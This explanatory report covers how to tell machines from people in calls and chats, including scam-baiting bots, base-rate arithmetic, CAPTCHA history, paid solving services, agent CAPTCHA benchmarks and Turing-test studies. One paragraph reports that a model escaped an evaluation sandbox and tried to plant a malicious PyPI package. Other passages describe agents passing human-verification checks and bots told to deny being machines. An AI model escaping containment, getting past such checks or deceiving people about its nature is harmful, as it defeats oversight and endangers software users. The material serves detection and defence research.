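# Detecting and governing conversations where both parties may be machines

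## What has to be decided when the other party may be a machine

Some phone calls and text conversations now have software at both ends. The people who run such software, and the people who deal with it, have to work out what the other party is, who sent it, and whether to do what it asks.

The Australian company Apate runs scam-baiting bots for banks and telephone companies. These programs pose as victims to waste scammers' time or collect information. Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, told Marketplace in *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers* (2025) that his bots sometimes ended up talking to a scammer's bot instead of a person. Such calls were still a minority, and the company kept some of them going because even a scammer's bot reveals the type of fraud and the personal details it is seeking. By October 2026, Apate's bots had held 2.5 million conversations with suspected scammers,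 and the Australian telecoms company TPG had diverted nearly 590,000 suspicious calls to them, according to Apate figures reported in Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*.

The other case involves no crime. Google's AI assistant, Gemini, can phone a business to book a table, place an order or ask whether a product is in stock. According to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026), it goes through the company's automated menu and waits on hold until an employee answers. Until then, the customer's software is dealing with the company's software, and there may be no one listening at either end.

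### PARRY and DOCTOR, 1972

Two programs conversed over a computer network as early as 18 September 1972. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY at Stanford to imitate a person with paranoid schizophrenia. DOCTOR played a psychotherapist, largely by turning the patient's statements back into questions. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) contains the transcript and appeared in the Request for Comments series, the memos in which the network's engineers circulated their work. PARRY ran at Stanford's AI laboratory and DOCTOR at the research company BBN, and a connection from the University of California, Los Angeles reached both.

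*PARRY Parries Again* (Shrager, 2026) explains that the 1972 program DOCTOR descended from a version of ELIZA that Bernie Cosell wrote in Lisp, though people often describe it as the original ELIZA that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. In April 2026, Rupert Lane got PARRY running again and had it converse with Weizenbaum's original, copying each line across by hand.

The conversation in the 1972 transcript makes no progress. PARRY's line "I went to the races" and DOCTOR's "I am not sure I understand you fully" each appear six times. DOCTOR built many of its replies by swapping the pronouns in PARRY's last sentence, which sometimes produced errors such as "Do you wish that you did get I?" PARRY's script included irritated lines, and it printed several. One was "The way you repeat yourself is getting ridiculous", but its next line was about the racetrack again. At the end PARRY printed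 a goodbye and DOCTOR printed a bill for $399.29.

Anyone reading the 1972 conversation can tell within a page, from the loops and broken grammar, that neither party is a person. Yet neither program's replies ever treat the repetition as a sign of what the other might be. This had no consequences then, but it matters when a bot can hand over an account number or accept a booking.

### Who is on each end, and who gains from hiding it

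A bot is any software that takes a turn in a conversation. DOCTOR was one, and so is a recorded menu that asks callers to press 1 for billing. An AI agent is a bot that runs on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce replies of its own) and can also act, for example by placing a call, filling in a form or paying. Gemini is an AI agent by this definition. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that its American users can have it make calls and pay by card. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys a bot and is responsible for it, and the counterparty is whoever or whatever is on the other side of the conversation.

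The idea of an operator doesn't quite fit assistants. Google deploys Gemini, but a user gives it a task. If Gemini books a table for ten and nobody comes, the restaurant might want to complain to either Google or the user.

There are four pairings, since each side can be a person or a machine and it matters which side made contact. Two people can deceive each other without software. According to Lacsina, Apate began when Kaafar took a suspicious call at a family picnic and pretended for 44 minutes to fall for it. Both he and the caller were human, and each hid their intentions.

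Honest operators, like scammers, have a reason to hide that a machine is contacting someone, because people may hang up if they know. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has been testing an assistant that phones businesses, and TechSpot reported that businesses began hanging up once they realised an AI was calling. Meta then tried using human contractors for some of the calls, but the plan fell through because of privacy concerns and trouble with some call-centre operators. Google, by contrast, opens each Gemini call with a statement that an automated system is calling from Google, and businesses can opt out of the calls, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*. Google's policy is more honest, though presumably some businesses hang up when they hear the statement.

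When a person calls and a machine answers, being recognized as a machine matters most for a scam-baiting bot, which is worth very little to its operator once the scammer sees through it. Kaafar told Marketplace that his bots limit their response delay to about 300 milliseconds, roughly what people expect from one another in conversation. Recognition matters much less for an ordinary company's service bot, because the caller rang the company on purpose and will usually put up with a machine if it provides what they called for, such as a refund.

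A service that appears to be AI can also conceal the people behind it. Facebook M, an earlier assistant from Meta, passed for an AI service but turned out to rely on people.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models fraud conversations between two machines whose operators both want to stay hidden. If a scammer's bot mistakes a baiting bot for a victim, it may reveal a mule account, a bank account that receives and passes on stolen money, which the scammer then has to retire. If the baiting bot gives itself away, its operator loses the email identity behind it. When a customer's assistant talks to a company's service bot, neither operator seems to have anything to gain from pretence. Knowing that both parties are machines therefore reveals little about whether either operator is honest, and it matters more whether the operators want the same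 outcome.

### Is it human, who answers for it, and is the request legitimate?

People often ask whether they are "talking to a bot" when they want to know something else, such as whether a call comes from their bank. It helps to ask separately whether the other party is human, who is responsible for it, and whether its request is legitimate.

Take a case in which the first question seems to have an answer. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email whose sender claimed to be "an autonomous AI agent" that had been reading signup forms. Suppose the claim is true. It tells the security writer Bruce Schneier what wrote to him, and it names nobody who would answer for what the agent does next. (It may also be false. A person can type the same words.)

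Knowing that the other party is human, and exactly who they are, does not settle whether to grant a request either. In authorised push payment fraud, a scammer manipulates the victim into sending the money personally. Satyam and colleagues point out that the warning signs a bank usually looks for in credentials, devices and timing are then absent, because the real customer is making the payment.

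A legitimate request does not reveal who or what made it. If a caller asks whether a shop has a certain kettle in stock, the shop can answer without caring whether the caller is a neighbour, Gemini or a system with no traceable operator. Who is behind the call starts to matter only when the caller wants to reserve the kettle or have it sent out on account, and whether the caller is a machine may never matter.

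Much effort goes into determining whether the other party is a machine when a different question matters more. A bank that blocked every machine would still pay out to human fraudsters, and it would turn away customers whose assistants were on legitimate business. In some situations it does matter whether the other party is human. A poll may be meant to count only people, and a scam-baiting operator wants to know whether its bots are tying up a person or a program. In those cases, the value of a test depends on a number that the test cannot supply.

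### What a positive test is worth

The base rate is the share of counterparties that are machines before anyone applies a test. Suppose a test flags 90% of machines but also wrongly flags 5% of people as machines. Those people are false positives. The probability that a flagged counterparty is a machine depends on the base rate as well as on these two percentages.

Suppose a company has 10,000 callers, 100 of them machines, and uses a test that catches 90% of machines but also flags 5% of people. The test flags 90 machines and 495 people, so only about 15% of flagged callers are machines. If half of the callers were machines, the same test would flag 4,500 machines and 250 people, and about 95% of flagged callers would be machines.

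Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result for any base rate b:

P(machine, given a flag) = 0.90 × b / (0.90 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b))

The calculation is quicker in odds. A machine is 18 times as likely as a person to trigger this test (0.90 divided by 0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and even odds become 18 to 1.

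| Machines among all callers | Chance that a flagged caller is a machine | Chance that an unflagged caller is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 49% |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. Where machines are rare, a flag means little, but a caller who passes is very likely human. Where nine callers in ten are machines, a flag is nearly conclusive, but a caller who passes is about as likely to be a machine as a person.

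When few parties are machines, the reliability of a flag depends mostly on the false positive rate. If 1% are machines, catching all of them would raise the share of flagged parties that are machines only from 15% to 17%. Cutting false positives from 5% to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 90%. A vendor who advertises only the share of bots a product catches leaves out the false positive rate, which matters more.

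Whether to act on a flag also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the company above hangs up on everyone flagged, it cuts off 495 people to stop 90 machines, which makes sense only if letting one machine through does more than 5.5 times the damage of cutting off one person. Scammers face a similar tradeoff. According to Satyam and colleagues, a scammer who drops a real victim by mistake misses one payment, while a scammer who trusts a baiting bot may lose a mule account.

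Their model also shows how the reasoning works over a whole conversation. The scammer starts with a belief based on how common baiting bots are. Each turn yields a weak signal, graded green, yellow or red, and the scammer uses Bayes' rule to update its belief. The starting belief matters a great deal. When baiting bots make up 5% of targets, the simulated scammer abandons fewer than 1% of conversations, and when they make up 80%, it abandons 77.6%. The simulated scammer knows the true share of bots, which a real one would have to guess.

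Combining evidence helps legitimate operators too, within limits. A second flag from the hypothetical test would raise the 15% to about 77% if the two results were independent, but often they will not be. For example, a caller who uses a speech aid may trigger two voice tests for the same reason, in which case the second flag adds almost no evidence.

An operator needs a recent base rate for its own line, because the rate differs from line to line and can change quickly. Calls that a telecoms company has already flagged as suspicious will have a very different rate from calls to a florist. In September 2026, only testers with a Pixel 11 phone could have Gemini call a business. By 17 November, Rijo reported, the feature was open to users in all but five American states. A restaurant that had tuned a bot detector over the summer would have been using an outdated rate by winter, even if the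 detector had not changed.

An operator can estimate the share of callers that are machines from the share that the test flags. The operator subtracts the 5% that would be flagged if every caller were a person, then divides by 0.85, the difference between the test's flagging rates for machines and people. With 585 flags in 10,000 calls, this gives 1%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the flagging rates. If the test really flags 5.5% of people, the same 585 flags imply a base rate of about 0.4%. Someone has to check the test against callers already known to be people or machines, and keep checking, since both the machines and the callers change.

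Tests for machines include the CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, and the analysis of text or speech during a conversation. They yield probabilities of the kind above. With credentials, the counterparty presents cryptographic proof of which agent is acting and who operates it, or proof that a real person is present. Credentials mainly help establish who is responsible for the bot, and they help only when the counterparty has one to show. Disclosure relies on the operator to announce the machine, by choice or because the law requires it. Honest operators may comply, but a scammer can have a bot recite Google's opening sentence word for word. Deciding whether to grant the refund or read out the account number requires a separate check, which a company also needs for human callers.

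## CAPTCHAs and the test for a human before the conversation starts

Websites usually test whether a visitor is human before any conversation starts. A visitor who wants to open an account, post a comment or start a chat must first solve a CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"). A program judges the result, unlike in a standard Turing test, where a human judge questions a hidden party. Over a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, according to *Robot Visions* (2026).

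Every design so far has rested on a guess about what software could not yet do, and the guesses have had short lives.

### From distorted text to mouse movements

In *Verification of a human in the loop*, Naor (1996) proposed that a web service should make each user solve a problem that is easy for people but that the best known programs often get wrong. The search engine AltaVista built the first practical version, which showed slightly distorted characters to stop bots from registering web pages in bulk. The test only had to defeat the text-recognition software then on sale.

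An online poll in November 1999 showed why websites might want to test whether their users are human. The news site Slashdot held a vote on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program the next day. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes the episode. Three of these researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon. The group had introduced the idea of a CAPTCHA in 2000 and designed the distorted word that Yahoo showed to people signing up for free email.

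The 2003 paper "CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA as a test that meets two conditions. At least a fraction α of the population must be able to pass it with probability greater than β. Any program that passes it with probability greater than η must also yield a solution to a hard problem in artificial intelligence, meaning one that no current program solves and that researchers agree is difficult. The second condition borrows from cryptography, where a designer shows that breaking a cipher would mean solving a problem widely believed to be hard.

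They argued that the test is therefore useful whether or not it is broken. Either it holds and the site can tell people from machines, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. This requires the test's code to be public, with only the random choices behind each puzzle kept secret. Otherwise an attacker could win by getting hold of a secret list of answers, without solving the AI problem.

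The early attacks on distorted text did not advance much either. reCAPTCHA, a service that Google later ran, showed two words, one with a known answer and one that scanning software had failed to read. The first word tested users, and they transcribed the second for free. A solver for reCAPTCHA appeared in December 2009. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) measured the solver's accuracy at 30% on images from early 2008 and 18% on images from late 2009, against 75 to 90% for people. reCAPTCHA changed its images again, and the solver fell out of use.

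Distorted text stopped being a useful test because neural networks became better at reading images in general. *Broken Gates* (2026) puts the success rates of published text solvers above 94%. Machines did learn to read, as the 2003 argument promised, but the people who broke CAPTCHAs seem to deserve little of the credit. By 2023, fewer than 12% of the popular sites that had a CAPTCHA used a text one, according to a study cited in *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, 2024).

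Designers next assumed that software could not recognise what a picture shows. Microsoft's Asirra required users to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers trained on public image collections defeated it. In Google's version, from 2013 and 2014, users had to click every picture in a grid of nine that contained a given object.

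Google paired the grid with a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot", and most visitors never see a puzzle. Ticking the box doesn't by itself show that the visitor is human. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the site also loads a script from the CAPTCHA service that records how the visitor behaves on the page, for example how the mouse moves. The service turns this record into a risk score and sends the visitor's browser a token, a string of characters that stands for the score. The browser passes the token to the site, whose server sends it to the service and gets back a verdict. Google's tokens expire after two minutes.

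reCAPTCHA v3 (2018) and Cloudflare's Turnstile (2022) dropped the puzzle altogether and rely on the score. With a score, each site chooses its own cut-off, and so chooses how many people to flag wrongly in order to catch more machines. Invisible scoring also fails the 2003 definition, because it works only as long as attackers do not know exactly which signals count. The assumption has changed from "software cannot solve this" to "software does not behave like this".

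That assumption is now doubtful too. In July 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser on a person's behalf, watched it tick Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box and continue its task. *Broken Gates* also cites a program that learned to produce mouse movements that passed reCAPTCHA v3 in 97.4% of attempts, though only in a simplified model of the screen.

### The price of a human answer

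The win-win argument for CAPTCHAs overlooked a third outcome, in which an attacker gets past the test without AI by paying a person to solve the puzzle. The attacker's software forwards the challenge to a solving service, where a worker answers it, and then continues with that answer. The bot gets through even though the test worked as designed, because a human did pass it.

Motoyama and colleagues studied this trade by buying answers and by signing up as workers. The going rate was about $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs in 2006 and as low as $1 by 2010, of which workers received 50 cents or a little more. The hundred best-paid workers at one service averaged $106 a month in December 2009 and $47 a month later, after a cut in bonuses. To find out where the workers lived, they submitted images with requests for the current time in 14 languages. Of the replies that gave a recognisable time, 78% matched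 China's time zone.

At those prices software could hardly compete. The researchers calculated that a solver costing $10,000 to develop and getting 30% of puzzles right would need 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than hiring people. A site would notice long before that and change its puzzles. The owner of one solving service told them he had tried automation and found it "a big waste of time".

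They concluded that a CAPTCHA adds a cost to an attack, so it stops only attackers who would gain less than that cost. In their email spam example, each message earned a spammer roughly $0.00001. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, each new email account cost $0.001 to open, which the spammer recovered after 100 messages. A provider that shut down spamming accounts before the hundredth message would make the business unprofitable, while a slower provider would only reduce the profit.

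The move to behavioural scoring did not raise the price of getting past a CAPTCHA. Nguyen and colleagues found that solving services charged $1 to $4 per thousand solves for the newer designs, and *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) gives the same range. The solver is a person using a mouse, who should get a good behaviour score, and the resulting token is not tied to the machine that will use it.

Nguyen and colleagues posed as workers at two CAPTCHA-solving services for 92 days and recorded 425,257 attacks on 1,417 sites. About 60% were aimed at Twitter, mostly to create accounts. Others targeted concert tickets, lawsuit payouts and Spanish visa appointments in China. The size of the market is unknown, but *Broken Gates* cites an estimate of between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

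### How often AI agents pass

Since 2025, researchers have compared AI agents with people at solving CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 modern types. People solved 93.3% of them, while the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) covers the same 20 types with a much larger set of puzzles, 4,000 of them held back for testing. Three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) solved between 49.4% and 69.2%, working from screenshots alone. The researchers also trained a small open model for the task, which raised its score from 11.4% to 71.7%. Two people using the same interface averaged 94.1%.

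Any gap, including one of 22 points, is enough in principle, because a site can ask for several puzzles in a row, as von Ahn and colleagues pointed out. But people fail some puzzles too. At the 2025 rates, and assuming that attempts are independent, three puzzles in a row would stop all but 6% of agents and let 81% of people through. Keeping the 2026 model's pass rate below 10% would take seven in a row, which only 65% of people would pass. Allowing an occasional miss would let more people through, but the site would then need even more puzzles to keep the model below 10%.

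Pass rates differ widely between types of puzzle. Wu, Xue and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 20 tasks. It passed over 96% of the time on simple ones and as little as 2.5% on those that needed physical manipulation or several steps of reasoning. In *CaptchaArena*, four of the 20 types account for three-fifths of the remaining gap between the trained model and people. A benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to the security of a site that uses only one type. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *MirrorCAPTCHA* by collecting the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites, sorting them into 18 categories and weighting each category by how often someone following links would run into it. Their small model, trained on synthetic puzzles, finished 9.4% ahead of the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

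Tests on deployed CAPTCHAs are rarer. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2025) presents a solver called Halligan, which passed 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types without any training on them. The researchers also signed it up at services that normally employ people to solve CAPTCHAs. Over 30 days, it solved an average of 70.6% of the challenges it received there, all of them new to it.

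Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports that on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. The benchmark included only 75 trials in all, and each allowed several attempts. On the hardest kind of grid, where one object spreads across many squares, no model got more than 2% of the images right. Roundtable was building a system to authenticate humans, so it stood to gain from the result.

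Slowness explains some of the failures. GPT-5 kept selecting and unselecting the same squares until the challenge timed out. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, o3 broke puzzles into many small steps that people take without noticing.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the transcript of an incident in which its model Mythos 5 got onto the open internet during an evaluation of its hacking skills, because of a mistake in the set-up. The model tried to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public index of Python software, but it needed an account, and the sign-up page had an hCaptcha challenge. Hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages are about this challenge, according to Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of the model trying to find the shape that did not match, going over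 the same few images until the challenge expired. The CAPTCHA delayed the agent a great deal, which is about what Motoyama and colleagues would have predicted, but the malicious package still ended up in the index.

A puzzle that is hard for language models can still be easy for other software. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (September 2026) describes a study at Bern University of Applied Sciences that used a picture-rotation puzzle with only eight possible answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 67 seconds for the puzzle and got seven of ten right, while GPT-4o and Grok each got one. A short conventional script got all ten right, in 0.006 seconds each.

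The older defence of changing the puzzle is also weakening. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of a study of a solver that improves with use. The solver passes 85.4% of challenges across 16 classes and usually learns an unfamiliar class after one or two encounters. In a simulated year, the CAPTCHA operator changed its images every month to defeat the solver, which recovered every time. In 2010 the site could change faster than the attacker could adapt. If the simulation is a fair guide, that advantage is gone for picture puzzles, though a real operator may be more inventive than a simulated one.

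Solving CAPTCHAs with software has also become cheaper. Halligan cost $0.024 per challenge in 2025, according to *Robot Visions*. Counting failed attempts, that is about $40 per thousand solved, at least ten times what a human worker costs. The solvers that *Robot Visions* tested in 2026 run on an ordinary computer with no fee per query.

Designers have responded with puzzles that move, because today's agents mostly see a page as a series of still pictures. Most of the tasks in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) cannot be solved from one screenshot and a little reasoning. This approach is reasonable for now, but like distorted text, it relies on a current weakness of machines. The scores above all come from models released before the autumn of 2026, some of them already a year old. In October 2026, *CaptchaAgent* (2026) raised the best result on the original 225 puzzles to 46.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro,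 a model from 2025, by improving the software around the model. The scores are better read as a minimum for what agents can do today.

### Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle

If agents increasingly give the right answers, a site can look at how they reach them. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with eight models and ten types of puzzle. In the ordinary setting, only the final answer counted. In the stricter one, the clicks and drags that led to the answer also had to follow rules, for example that a dragging motion be plausible or that a click land near the middle of the target. Eight of the ten puzzle types had such rules.

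| Model | All ten types, answer only | Five types, harder versions | Eight types, answer only | Same eight, process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

The model that did best when only answers counted lost nearly three-quarters of its success once the process counted too. However, these models had no particular reason to imitate human hand movements, and the experiment does not show how well a model would do if an attacker trained it to.

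*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the way a participant does a task can separate people from AI agents better than the score can. The researchers gave 97 people 30 short tasks, mostly classics of cognitive psychology such as mentally rotating shapes or remembering a sequence, each taking under a minute. They also ran three AI agents through the whole set 50 times each. The agents scored about as well as people on 13 of the tasks. On those 13, a classifier given only the scores had an AUC of 0.55. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random agent as more machine-like than a random person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier given details of how each participant did the task, such as the order of their clicks or their reaction to a loss, reached 0.88.

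An AUC of 0.88 is impressive in a laboratory but less so for screening visitors to a website. Suppose the classifier's scores for people and for agents follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of people would then catch only about half of the agents. If 1% of visitors are machines, about one in eleven flagged visitors would be a machine. Giving visitors several tasks in a row would improve accuracy but take more of their time.

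The second half of the study tested imitation on three of the tasks. The three commercial agents' behaviour was between 1.07 and 1.65 standard deviations from people's. Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments, was 0.44 away and passed for human in 44% of runs. When the researchers trained models directly on the features that the classifier measured, the distance shrank to 0.22, but it rose to 0.66 on tasks that these models had not trained for. So an attacker who knows what a site measures can come close to faking it, but will find this much harder without that knowledge. The defence therefore again relies on secrecy, which von Ahn and colleagues wanted to rule out.

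Three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, and the same three ran the reCAPTCHA test for Roundtable. Their results favour the kind of product they build, except for the part about imitation, which is some reason to trust that part.

### A vendor's figure and the cost to visitors

The most confident defence of CAPTCHAs also comes from a company that sells them. In *hCaptcha CAPTCHAs*, hCaptcha (2026) wrote in February that it regularly sees total attack traffic fall by 70 to 90% after a site installs its product for large companies, even if the site already had other protection.

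The company does not give the number of sites or explain how it counts an attack. If its own detector does the counting, the total leaves out attacks that get past the detector. A site is also likely to buy protection during a period of heavy attacks, which would probably have eased anyway. And because the product combines puzzles with invisible scoring, the figure doesn't show how much the puzzles contribute. The drop may still be real. Attackers who can choose among thousands of sites will often leave one that has become more expensive to attack, and hCaptcha itself lists raising the attacker's cost among the purposes of a CAPTCHA. Its figure is believable as a measure of attackers moving elsewhere, but it's weak evidence that the tests can tell people from machines.

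CAPTCHAs also take up honest visitors' time. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA v2 on a real university service, found that users took an average of 1.85 seconds to complete the checkbox and 10.3 seconds to solve the picture puzzle. It estimated that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2 in total, worth $6.1 billion in wages, or about $7.45 an hour. At that rate, one picture puzzle takes about two cents' worth of an honest visitor's time, while an attacker can buy the answer from a solving service for between a tenth and four-tenths of a cent.

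*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) tested a wider range of designs and found average solving times of 3.6 to 42.7 seconds. Where it compared people with bots built by other researchers, people got 50 to 85% right and the bots scored higher.

An average pass rate doesn't show whether some people cannot pass at all. The 2003 definition requires only that a fraction α of people succeed, so with α at 95%, a test that shuts out one person in twenty meets it. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that colour-blind people might do badly on some tests, and that a person's first language could matter too. Motoyama and colleagues used the effect of language to learn where the paid solvers came from, by writing puzzles in 21 languages. On the English version, which spelled out digits as words, five of the six services got only 38 to 62% right.

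Blind visitors can't do picture puzzles, so many services offer a spoken alternative. *Broken Gates* lists the spoken version among those that ordinary speech recognition defeats, but a site that removes it locks out people who have no other way in. Behavioural scoring may spare them the puzzle, but someone who navigates by keyboard or has a tremor will presumably leave a less typical trace than most, and the site can't tell why a score is unusual. Behavioural scoring also needs a script that watches the visitor, and Help Net Security notes that the rotating pictures in the Bern study came from sites whose visitors switch such scripts off to avoid tracking.

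### What a site can still use one for

A CAPTCHA still suits actions that are worth little to an attacker individually and do harm only in bulk, such as posting spam comments or creating throwaway accounts, because it adds a small expense to each one. It works better when the site adds a second check soon afterwards. By 2010, for example, Google had begun asking for confirmation by text message once someone had opened several accounts from one address. A site can spare other visitors by showing the puzzle only to traffic that already looks suspicious. It can also watch for sudden changes in the pass rate, which often mean that a new solver is in use.

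A CAPTCHA does little to protect anything valuable. If a successful request brings in a $20 voucher, a solving fee of less than half a cent is no deterrent. A CAPTCHA also can't help a site admit customers' AI assistants while keeping out other bots, because it treats both alike. Such a site needs assistants to identify themselves, for example by signing their traffic. A site that lets each person act only once needs something like a personhood credential, because one worker can solve a thousand puzzles.

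A CAPTCHA token shows only that somebody, somewhere, passed the test in the last couple of minutes, not who will type the messages that follow. A person can tick the box and then hand the chat to a bot straight away.

A CAPTCHA would make the Slashdot poll only slightly safer today. At current prices, solving services would charge between $21 and $85 to solve one for each of MIT's 21,156 votes.

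## Telling a machine from a person in a text conversation

Once a chat has started, an operator has to judge whether the other party is a person or a machine from its messages and, sometimes, a record of how they were typed. People who judge from the messages alone now do no better than chance if the machine has good instructions.

### How well people judge

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had five minutes. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight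 messages per round.

Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of rounds when it was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same persona. The figures fell to 36% and 38% with a plainer prompt that mainly told the model to convince the judge it was human. ELIZA, the 1960s program from which DOCTOR descended, reached 23%.

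A score of 73% means that judges usually found the model more convincing than the real person in the other window. They compared both with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a model with the right prompt can match their idea of a person better than a real student does. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

The judges were laypeople who had only five minutes per round. In a replication with 15-minute rounds and nearly three times as many messages, judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of rounds and Llama in 56%. (OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.) Judges who knew more about language models or frequently used chatbots did no better. All the judges knew that exactly one of the two parties they were talking to was a machine, which people outside a laboratory don't know.

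Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested whether judges could tell ChatGPT 5.2 from a person in Finnish. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had expected Finnish to reveal the model, because it has much less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Judges who relied on the language, especially slang, were wrong more often than right. Those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did best, though only 24 of the 178 judgements made during the games were based on this.

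Knowing the person may not help much either. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, which is consistent with guessing but also with a moderate ability to tell the two apart.

### Asking directly, or setting a task

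The simplest check is to ask whether the other party is a machine, as judges did in 19% of Jones and Bergen's Turing test rounds. The answer mostly depends on how the operator has set up the bot, so asking works unless the operator has told the bot to deny being a machine.

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested this question alongside other checks. In early 2026 they had nine AI agents each complete an online survey 40 times, instructed to pose as a human of a given age and sex. Three agents ran entirely on free software on a local computer, two combined free browser software with a commercial model, and four were commercial products. For each group, the table gives the lowest and highest share of runs in which each check caught an agent.

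| Check | Three free agents | Two mixed agents | Four commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about AI use | 0% | 0–40% | 0–8% |
| Picture of a false optical illusion | 8–43% | 0–23% | 0–25% |
| Hidden checkbox | 50–70% | 80–95% | 3–100% |
| Log of pasted text | 0% | 0% | 0% for two, 100% for two |
| Planted instruction, most effective version | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 score | 8–30% | 0% | 0–100% |

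The picture question is meant to be easy for people and hard for software. It shows something that resembles a famous illusion but isn't one, and a model may answer from memory instead of examining the picture. GPT-4o never made this mistake. *Bot or Human?* (2023) proposed a set of such questions, including ones on manipulating symbols and producing randomness. They exploited weaknesses in that year's models, and better models remove those weaknesses, as happened with CAPTCHAs.

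People also improvise their own tests. In a 2023 online game, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, and according to Wellyanto and colleagues they guessed right in 60% of the games against bots. Some players made requests that a well-behaved model refuses, such as asking for offensive language. *Human or Not?* (2023), which describes the game, reports that these players guessed right in 64.9% of their games against bots. The gain is small, and no company could use this tactic on its customers. In Jones and Bergen's rounds, the judges who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate, though they may have been better judges to begin with. Questions about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. Models are trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as being in love.

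### Typing, timing and memory

An operator can record how text is entered on a web page or app that it controls. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) lists the usual measurements: the time between keystrokes, how long each key is held, how often the typist makes corrections, the path of the mouse, and switches to another window. People differ from browsing agents on most of these. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), people type more slowly and much less evenly than agents, and they often press the next key before releasing the last.

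In Rilla and colleagues' survey, one commercial agent filled four of five text boxes in about a tenth of a second each, which no person could do. But the free agents took about three seconds per box, and their timing was closer to people's than the commercial agents' was. Checking for pasted text caught two agents on every run and never caught the other seven. This check would also flag a customer who pastes an order number.

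Condrey (2026) points out in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* that typing patterns can show that a person typed the text, but not that the person composed it. When messages come by email, text message or a messaging app run by someone else, the only timing the operator can see is when each message arrives. A bot can easily delay its replies, and Jones and Bergen made theirs wait in proportion to the length of the messages.

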